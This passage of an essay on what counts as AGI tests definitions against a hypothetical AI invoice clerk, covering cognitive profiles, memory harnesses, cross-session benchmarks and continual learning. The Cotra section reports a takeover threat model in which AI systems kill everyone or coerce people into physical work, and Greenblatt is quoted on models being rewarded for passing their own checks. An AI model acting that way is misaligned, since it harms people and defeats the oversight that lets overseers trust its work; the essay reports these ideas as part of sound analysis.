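In March 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a different list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, "generation" (producing text, speech or actions), metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

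Both lists have ten items, but the items differ. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks total, while DeepMind's researchers would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. DeepMind's list treats social cognition as a separate item, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains. DeepMind's list is more helpful for understanding mistakes at work because it separates learning from memory. This distinguishes a clerk who never learned the rule about deposits from one who applied it for a week and then forgot it. Memory on this list also includes remembering to act on a cue, such as releasing a held payment once the supplier's credit note arrives.

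Burnell and colleagues propose a test in three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

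The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. This is a more definite standard than "a well-educated adult", because anyone can see who was in the sample. But it is an odd standard for a worker. Fewer than half of adults would beat the median on all ten faculties. The share would be only one in 1,024 if the scores were unrelated, but they are surely related, so it would be larger than that. Yet the median adult has never kept a firm's accounts. Todd makes this point about comparisons with ordinary people in general, noting that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than randomly selected humans.

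The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and contains no scores for real ones. It describes existing tests as inadequate, with large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for those four abilities and for executive functions, with results due on 1 June. Learning, which matters a great deal to employers, was therefore among the abilities that researchers were least able to measure.

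Burnell and colleagues see their tests as a complement to trials at work. They call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the workflows it will actually handle, and they say researchers still need to show how a weakness in one faculty affects practical performance. If an AI clerk misbooked the crate deposits, the manager would know that it had failed. Its developers might be able to tell from a cognitive profile whether it had never learned the rule, had forgotten it, or hadn't recognised a crate as a similar case. That would be valuable, but the profile would then be a way to explain performance at work, and the developers could confirm the explanation only by observing the clerk's work.

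### Breadth and depth

DeepMind had earlier tried to separate two things that people run together when they argue about AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, laid out "Levels of AGI" as a grid. Its columns distinguish narrow systems from general ones, and its rows show how well a system performs:

- An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
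- A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile.
- An "exceptional" system reaches the 99th.
- A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

These percentiles cover only people with the relevant skill, so the grid would compare a bookkeeping system with people who can keep books. The chess computer Deep Blue was exceptional but narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was general but emerging, because it reached the competent level on only a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code. A competent AGI would need to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought competent AGI best matched what people had usually meant by AGI. Todd writes that, according to a 2025 update of the paper, no system had yet reached it.

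The grid separates two complaints about a system: that it can't do enough things, and that it does them badly. Better performance on familiar tasks answers only the second. The paper also gives two reasons not to define AGI by economic results. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. And laws, ethical worries or social attitudes might keep a capable system out of work, so its potential should count whether or not anyone deploys it. Nilsson similarly accepted that a job might be automatable before anyone had automated it.

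Morris and colleagues are closer to the employee standard than these objections suggest. They treat two abilities any manager would want, learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, as prerequisites for generality. They grade autonomy on a separate scale, outside the grid.

### Intelligence without initiative

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the much stronger claim that AI already has human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, and their co-authors Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen work on machine learning and linguistics. The paper begins with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

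The UC San Diego researchers' argument depends on holding machines to the same standard as people. Erika Johnson reported for the university that they say general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They say it also doesn't require a brain like ours or superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we never look inside other people's heads to check for understanding. We infer it from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they think we should do the same with machines.

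They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass Turing's test. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier would require revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes either. The four conclude that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that this is more than we require of people before crediting them with general intelligence.

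They admit that these models don't form their own goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked, and argue that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. They similarly treat speed, efficiency and profitability as things that intelligence may produce.

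The oracle is a good example of how a system can be intelligent even if it acts only when asked. If the wholesaler had a system that could correctly answer any question about an invoice, it would be strange to call it unintelligent because it did nothing between questions. Whether a system starts by itself also depends partly on whoever sets up the harness, since they can have it start the system at six every morning.

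The changed bank details are a harder case. Even if the oracle would answer correctly when asked whether the change looked like fraud, somebody still has to think of asking. Noticing that there is a question seems to be an important cognitive task, and Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence covers almost all cognitive tasks that humans can do. So their definition appears to include at least part of what an employer calls initiative, even if it does not include the freedom to act on it.

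Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised related objections. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He thought the remark about moral responsibility did not answer this. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to expect physical abilities. They had argued that people would readily call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replied that the alien might well be intelligent and still not meet their definition of AGI.

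The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a big enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything typed at it, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that when we credit another person with intelligence, we already know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and we can reasonably take that into account. Morris and colleagues take the opposite view, that definitions should focus on capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. Maudlin's argument also counts against the employee test, since months of good work are still only behaviour. A table with an entry for every situation that could arise at the wholesaler's in the spring could do the clerk's job. Although the wholesaler, who only wants the invoices done, needn't care how the system works, anyone who agrees with Maudlin can take a good employment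 record as evidence of intelligence, but not as a definition of it.

*Nature* also published a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen's group relied on the wrong behaviour. Benchmarks test isolated skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train their models on the tests or on data that closely resembles them. The three write that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. A well-known 2007 definition described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They argue that language models fall short of this standard because they have no persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

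Their most useful evidence comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers even when the material included explicit statements of uncertainty. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would miss this difference, which matters in jobs such as approving payments, where a clerk who was equally sure about every payment would eventually approve a fraudulent one.

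The reply is less convincing about autonomy. It lists autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original criteria for AGI, but doesn't explain why an oracle couldn't be generally intelligent. Marcus is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, which awards no points for acting independently. The three complain that others have redefined AGI in economic terms, but they also cite economic evidence, including studies which, by their account, found that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical occupation, and an estimate that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This seems sensible, because failure at ordinary work is a reason to doubt that a system is general, even if intelligence isn't defined by work. But the studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about a model released in September 2026.

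### Milestones instead of a word

Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, tries not to use the term AGI, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she disagreed with a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, partly because it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. But she didn't think this was the most interesting argument to have, and proposed a different milestone of a completely self-sufficient AI population.

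She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the buildings and the power supply to keep running. They would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres to multiply. Later they would have to do new science to find substitutes for whatever ran out.

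Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because it is closely tied to the risk she cares about. AI systems that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would also destroy themselves. She notes that they might take control earlier by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work, so it isn't safe to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment, which Morris and colleagues wanted to keep out of the definition of AGI. If AI systems could run a power station but people still ran it, a population of those systems might not survive without us. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important.

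Self-sufficiency requires far more than doing an invoice clerk's job. An AI system could do every office job in the country and still be unable to replace a worn-out electrical transformer. Self-sufficiency is also hard to verify. Nobody can run the test, so observers would have to judge by how much of the supply chain already runs without people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when humans still do scattered tasks and it isn't clear how replaceable they are. She agrees with supporters of the employee standard about what AI lacked in early 2026. In a footnote, she says that gaps in on-the-job learning and flexible long-term memory help explain why AI agents do worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at single tasks.

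She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She suspected many people who say we already have AGI would find this view "absolutely crazy", and she saw that as a point in its favour. Phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" let people with very different expectations believe they agree.

Todd also wants to replace the word AGI, and proposes a list of milestones instead. These include AI that can automate coding, AI research, scientific research in general, or its own production, including chips and solar panels. Another is AI that can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled human would cost. That is close to the employee standard, but adds a price limit that Ng's test lacks. Someone who gives up the word AGI can therefore keep the employee test as one milestone among several, without deciding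 whether passing it amounts to general intelligence. The disadvantage, Todd admits, is that more precise terms are much less catchy.

### Scoring the definitions

If the term "AGI" stays in use, people need a way to compare definitions of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) rates a definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it says clearly if autonomy is necessary, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether the same rule would mean the same thing in a few years. A definition rates high on autonomy if it states a clear position, even if the position is that autonomy doesn't matter.

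The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement and scores one example of each.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work, as in OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
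| Levels of performance and generality | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Results on human mental tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The grid of Morris and colleagues represents the family based on levels, and the Hendrycks framework represents the one based on mental tests. The last family follows François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it wasn't prepared for. His definition conflicts with the argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. They are right about chess, but an employer wouldn't keep a clerk who needed ten years to master pallet deposits, so the employee standard is closer to Chollet's definition on this point.

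Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine the ratings into a total. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who would profit from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. The Charter's definition, for example, comes from a laboratory that would be judged by it and doesn't disclose who may revise it. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on would at least have settled who certifies a verdict.

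The paper then applies the scheme to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition that counts success at chosen tasks supports this claim; those based on levels, mental tests or skill-learning puzzles don't. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Aguilera Briones traces the disagreement to the phrase "well-educated adult". In the Hendrycks framework, AGI must match such a person in all ten domains, while people who say that AGI has arrived often use the same phrase but count only the tasks where AI does better.

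These verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in an ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles. Astra has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, so the skill-learning verdict might now be different. The two versions aren't directly comparable, which is why this family gets only a partial rating for stability. One person chose, sorted and scored the definitions, and the paper acknowledges that independent evaluators still need to try the scheme.

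Aguilera Briones doesn't score an employee test. But by the same rules, "can hold a job" would probably score well on autonomy if it specified how much independence the job required. It would score badly on breadth if one job were enough. Ng's version, in which a judge keeps the job secret until the test, should score better on breadth because the scheme gives credit for tests a system couldn't have prepared for.

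### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

Suppose two managers at a wholesaler watch the same AI clerk for three months. It answers every question about an invoice correctly, forgets corrections unless someone puts a note in front of it, and never phones anybody. One manager calls it AGI because it can answer any question. The other says it can't be AGI because she could never leave it in charge. If they also agree about what it would do next week, or with a better file of notes, then no further test of the clerk will settle their disagreement, because they differ only about what "AGI" means. They could avoid the argument by saying "answers any question" and "can hold the job" instead.

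Now suppose one of them expects that a note about pallets will be enough for the system to book the crate deposits correctly, while the other expects it to repeat the March mistake. This is a factual disagreement, which they can settle by giving the system the note and a crate invoice.

The exchange in *Nature* contains both kinds of dispute. Whether something that never acts unprompted deserves to be called generally intelligent depends on the definition, so no experiment could settle it. Experiments can test whether a model that does well on a benchmark stays reliable when conditions change a little, and Marcus and his co-authors expect that it often won't. Cotra's forecast offers another way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. Two people who both say that AGI has arrived may give very different odds on a self-sufficient AI population by 2036, and we can learn more about what they believe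 from those odds than from their shared use of the term.

Disputes about the word can still matter. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here, and life goes on much as before, they will conclude that AGI was never a big deal and won't be ready for systems that can do nearly everything a person can. While the AGI clause was in force, billions of dollars also depended on the word, so OpenAI and Microsoft had reason to disagree about whether to call a model AGI even if they agreed about everything it did.

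## Whether stored context counts as the system's own memory

Suppose the wholesaler's AI clerk books a haulier's pallet deposit correctly in April, a month after the manager explained the rule. It could do so because its harness had saved the rule in a file and showed it to the model again when the haulier's invoice arrived. The manager, who sees only the accounts, would naturally conclude that the clerk had remembered. A researcher who deleted the file would find no trace of the rule in the model, and might conclude that the harness was compensating for a system that can't remember.

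Their dispute is partly about what "memory" means. But they may also expect different things of the clerk in May, because every way of supplying past information loses some of it.

### Four ways to carry work forward

The simplest method is a long context window. Each time the model acts, the harness gives it every earlier invoice, instruction and reply, so at first nothing is lost. But the record grows with every invoice, the model has to process all of it again, and eventually it no longer fits. One remedy is to drop the oldest material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that did this whenever the history passed 175,000 characters. This would work badly for the clerk, because the manager explained deposits in March and her explanation would be among the first things dropped.

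Another remedy, which OpenAI calls compaction, is to summarise the earlier work and continue from the summary. This keeps the main points for longer but omits whatever seemed unimportant at the time. In March, the summary might leave out two short deliveries from the packaging firm because they looked like unrelated slips. By May they would be the start of a pattern that the clerk could no longer see.

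A third method stores notes outside the context window and searches them when they might be relevant. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent retrieves stored information into its active context, does some work, and updates the store. A good note records where a fact applies as well as the fact itself. In the scheme in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026), each entry specifies the object, project and period it applies to. General knowledge and a user's preferences go in one layer, and the procedures and progress of a particular project go in another. For example, a note about deposits might apply to all suppliers, while a note to hold one disputed invoice would apply only until the credit note arrives.

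A system that relies on searchable notes may never write the note it needs. It may write one about pallets and not find it when an invoice mentions crates, or it may find a note that is no longer true. *Supersede* (2026) studies an agent that rewrites a limited set of notes after each session and later answers from the notes alone. If the agent fails to overwrite an old value, it has no other information that would reveal the mistake. A clerk with this problem might keep paying into a supplier's old bank account for weeks after the supplier gave proper notice of the change.

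The fourth method preserves the model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in private text before they act, and some harnesses discard this text after each action. The context then records what the model did but not why. On Wednesday, the clerk would see that it had held an invoice on Tuesday, but not that it was waiting for a call from the warehouse. Preserving the reasoning keeps this information available during a piece of work, but it also fills the context window, so over a long job the harness still has to summarise or drop some of it.

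### The case against counting it

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose framework gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories, call these methods "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. A very large context window uses working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. In their view this is inefficient, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They consider search a poor substitute too, because it fetches facts from a database without building up experience that the system can draw on as a whole.

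Their test rules follow from this. The evaluator presents some information, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the information in a new session with external tools turned off. The system might have to reproduce a phone number, or clean up a dataset with a procedure it learned the week before. If it could look up the answers, the test wouldn't show much about its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

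*RPMem* (2026) presents a memory of roughly this kind, which carries information between sessions in learned parameters rather than in written notes. On PERMA, a test of memory across sessions, it raised the scores of five language models by about 6 to 20 percentage points compared with showing the model either no history or all of it, whichever worked better.

The best argument against counting stored notes as a system's own memory is probably that the system has to look for them. When a person who has absorbed the rule about deposits sees a crate, the crate reminds her of the rule without her deciding to consult it. A system with a notes file needs a search that connects crates to pallets, or it has to check the deposit rule for every invoice. The note is useless if nothing prompts the system to look it up.

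*Continual Learning*, a blog post on the Hendrycks framework, takes a position in between. It accepts that a model that could read and write an external memory as needed would have made significant progress towards long-term storage, but doesn't count this as continual learning, which also requires the system to generalise from what it has stored. On this view, the clerk's file could count as memory even if the clerk never got better at the job.

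The rule about external tools is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example, but they don't specify whether a notes file that the system writes for itself is an external tool too. If it is, better note-taking can never raise the score. Otherwise, a recent model with a good harness might no longer score zero.

### The case for counting it

Employees rely on external memory. A clerk has a calendar, a folder for each supplier and years of old email, and no manager would judge her work without them. An employer hires her together with these aids, and would presumably hire an AI system together with its harness. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it recommends tests that use the same settings as its products. It points out that benchmark scores also depend on the settings, harness and prompts that the evaluator chose. The argument may still be right even though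 OpenAI has an obvious interest in it, since its own settings raise its scores.

The comparison with a notebook is imperfect, though. A human clerk who lost her notebook would still remember roughly what was in it and could rebuild most of it, while an AI clerk that lost its stored context would be back where it was on its first day.

It also matters who keeps the notes. If someone in the accounts office writes the AI clerk's notes, corrects them and decides which ones it sees, that person is sharing the clerk's job and doing a good part of the remembering. The case for calling the notes the system's own memory is much stronger if the system decides what to write, finds it again and corrects it without help. It then matters little to an employer whether the information is in a file or in the weights, though it still matters to a psychologist who wants to know what the model can do alone.

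### One model, two harnesses

The most striking recent evidence that the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then plan how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for the same model in two harnesses. Each score depends on how much reasoning the model was set to do.

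| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to keep during a game. It wrote them in its own dense shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves Astra's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read and compacts long conversations. The best run in this harness cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

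ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. All the information needed to solve a game is available, and each model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It regards the other harness as a separate test of how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it, and will publish both results from now on.

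People soon mixed up scores from the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, was Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 per cent. The improvement from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still very large, and it can't be due to a change of harness.

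The reason for the gap between Astra's own two scores is less certain. OpenAI's July experiment with Sol suggests that losing earlier reasoning may be part of it. In the official harness of the time, Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to interpret the game afresh. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Retained reasoning may also explain why extra reasoning effort made a big difference to Astra in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, since a model that can see its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again. But OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar set-up rather than the lost information.

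None of this is much evidence about memory over months. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and Astra's notes in the Standard harness only have to last for one game. The rules of a game are fixed, so there is no equivalent of a supplier changing banks. A system could score 100 per cent while starting every game with no memory of the previous one. The gap shows that the same weights can perform very differently depending on what a harness keeps during a short task, but it is no evidence that either harness would still have March's correction in May.

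### Tests that last longer than one session

Benchmarks for memory across sessions come closer to the clerk's problem. The older ones mostly test systems with questions about a long conversation. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses records of work instead.

The records come from AI agents that used web-based business software, such as a shop's administration pages. Each question comes with up to 500 records, or about 115 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The memory system reads the records in order and must later supply the evidence needed to answer questions about the workplace. Some questions are about where things are or how to carry out a routine task, while others are about "gotchas", recurring local problems that newcomers don't expect.

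Without the records, the best model tested answered 14.1 per cent of the questions. Wu and colleagues' best memory system, in which a coding agent searches the records as files, reached 72.5 per cent in May 2026. An ordinary coding agent reached 69.3 per cent but took about three minutes per question, and the strongest baseline built on conventional search reached 48.5 per cent. When the researchers gave a coding agent exactly the right records, it answered about 90 per cent of questions overall but only 52 per cent of those about gotchas, so finding the right records was evidently not the only difficulty.

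Answering a question about past work is still easier than using that information in later work. A clerk might correctly state a supplier's new account number when asked, and then pay the old account. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this by checking what the agent has changed in a simulated world, not what it answers. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links tasks over 2 to 16 sessions so that later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has bought a television in one session may later have to choose a stand that fits it. Agents with nearly perfect scores on an older test of conversational recall completed few of these tasks.

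*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering a full quarter. Its benchmark, PraxisMemBench, follows each of 20 simulated users through 25 sessions of daily life and work, and many tasks depend on something the user mentioned months earlier in simulated time. The user explains a preference or procedure once and leaves it out of later requests. Most tasks require the agent to combine its knowledge of the user with its knowledge of the procedure.

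The best method, a memory manager that Qin and colleagues trained, succeeded in 40.78 per cent of sessions, compared with 20.60 per cent for the memory built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On tasks that involved operating software, the same agent succeeded 83.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the correct memories and 37.9 per cent of the time with their own method, so most of the shortfall came from memory. The agent ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, however, and a stronger model such as Astra might do better.

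Two of their findings bear on the argument about notes. When the relevant information was more than a week old, scores fell by 30 points for the long context window, but by only 17.9 for a simple search system. And as the sessions went on, the three memory systems they examined had a smaller share of failures from missing information. The share of relational failures, in which a system didn't connect two pieces of information or retrieved one that didn't apply, rose from 59.8 to 72.9 per cent. This looks like the lack of integration that Hendrycks and colleagues complain about. But Qin and colleagues' manager keeps its memories in ordinary text files, and it did much better than the others after training in how to organise them, so at least some of the problem lies in how a system keeps its notes.

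Even this benchmark covers less than a quarter's work. The clerk would work about 65 days between March and May, rather than 25 sessions. At 20 invoices a day, she would take five weeks to process 500, the number of records in the larger version of *LongMemEval-V2*.

### What a memory criterion should specify

"Remembers its work" is too vague to test. *Harness the Memory* (2026) distinguishes eight demands on an agent's memory, including updating facts, resolving conflicts, using past failures and forgetting. An employer could manage with fewer, but a usable criterion would have to settle at least four points:

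- What the system must retain. For the clerk, this would include the manager's corrections, facts about suppliers, unfinished work and the reasons for holding a payment. It wouldn't include the wording of every email.
- How long it must retain it. The criterion should count the work in between as well as the days. A correction from early March might have to survive about 1,200 invoices by the end of May.
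- What happens to outdated facts. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), an answer counts as correct only if it avoids memories that later events have made invalid. The clerk should pay the supplier's new account, but an auditor would also want it to know which account it paid in March.
- Whose harness the system uses. The wholesaler cares most about the one it would buy, while a comparison between companies needs a common one. In either case, the evaluator should record who writes the notes and how much time staff spend correcting them.

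The last point should also cover changes of model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that companies routinely upgrade the model behind an agent's memory, clear the memory or move it elsewhere, and that none of the benchmarks it surveyed included such events. If the provider replaces the clerk's model in April, the notes file may survive unchanged, but the new model might search it differently or misread the old model's shorthand, so the evaluator should retest March's corrections after the upgrade.

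## Whether learning on the job requires changing the model

Suppose the manager's note about pallet deposits lasts until May and the AI clerk finds it every time. The clerk remembers the note, but it hasn't necessarily got better at its job. A person would also get faster and learn to handle cases nobody had explained to her. Some researchers think an AI system can improve like this if it has enough context and keeps good notes. Others think it can't become a real employee until its work changes its weights.

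### The saxophone argument

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for changing the model in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never improved. He could keep adjusting the instructions, but he couldn't give a model general feedback and watch it get better, as his human editors had. They had picked up many small things about what excited him and what his audience liked, without him designing a training exercise for each one.

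Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. A model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but it stays at that level.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, each student gets only one attempt. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. Patel thinks no child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, but he says users can teach a model only by writing better instructions.

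He conceded that models do learn within a session. When he replaced a bad paragraph with his own version and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Even with a summary of the session, Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

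The saxophone analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words. A rule about deposits fits in a sentence, and any competent bookkeeper could apply it straight away. The model that reads the clerk's notes also starts with much more knowledge of accounts than a beginner would. But some of the clerk's work may be more like playing the saxophone, such as sensing that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why.

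Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave an example closer to ordinary work. At a dinner, a biologist said that her job included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist would soon have another small task of the same kind. In Patel's view, employers value people because nobody has to build a training programme for every part of their job.

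Patel also pointed to the AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But training in advance can make sense even if models do learn on the job, because teaching Excel once is cheaper than teaching it again at every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and thought a human-level version might take another five to ten years.

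He still holds the main view in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026. The queue of saxophone beginners is now infinite, but he still thinks they could never write a text that let the next one play well at the first attempt. He doesn't believe AI systems can do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only write notes from session to session.

He seems to have changed his mind about what would happen once models can learn. In December, he expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would copy it and its model would learn less from each additional deployment. By August, he expected the returns to being ahead to accelerate, because the best model would attract the most complicated work and learn from it.

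### A difference of kind or of degree

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is wrong to want language models to be more like people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares the industry to aviation, where engineers stopped trying to build a bird and instead developed the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He expects language models to learn continually, but not in the way humans do. Models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he had found ChatGPT's memory feature much improved. He argues that if developers keep scaling up their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning without having to solve continual learning separately.

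Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Lambert thinks we already have AGI, and that it needn't be able to replace a person outright. Someone who defines AGI by the ability to hold a job won't accept that as an answer to Patel. But Lambert's prediction about context is a factual claim, and it would answer Patel if it's right. If an AI clerk with three months of records in its context did the job as well as a person with three months' experience, its weights wouldn't need to change.

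Leaders of AI companies also disagree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that learning within the context window might be enough.

Whether three months of work would fit in a context window depends on the kind of work. For someone who mostly reads and writes short messages, 30,000 tokens a day might be plenty, and a hypothetical window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days at that rate. But the records of AI agents using business software in *LongMemEval-V2* come to about 230,000 tokens each. If every invoice produced a record that long, an AI clerk who handled 20 a day would fill the same window in a little over three days. The clerk would then depend on summaries or notes, and Patel expects it to lose what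 it has learned when it does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, including its doubts about mass automation without further progress. But he disagreed with Patel about reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Patel had said that, unlike human learning, this wasn't a deliberate, adaptive process. Greenblatt's best guess is that people learn at work in much the same way. They notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and their brains adjust.

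On this view, AI systems are less reliable at judging whether they have done something well, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks. They also learn less from each example. Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree, and AI systems were improving at both. He thought simple fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast problems, though nobody had yet turned that into an easy-to-use feature.

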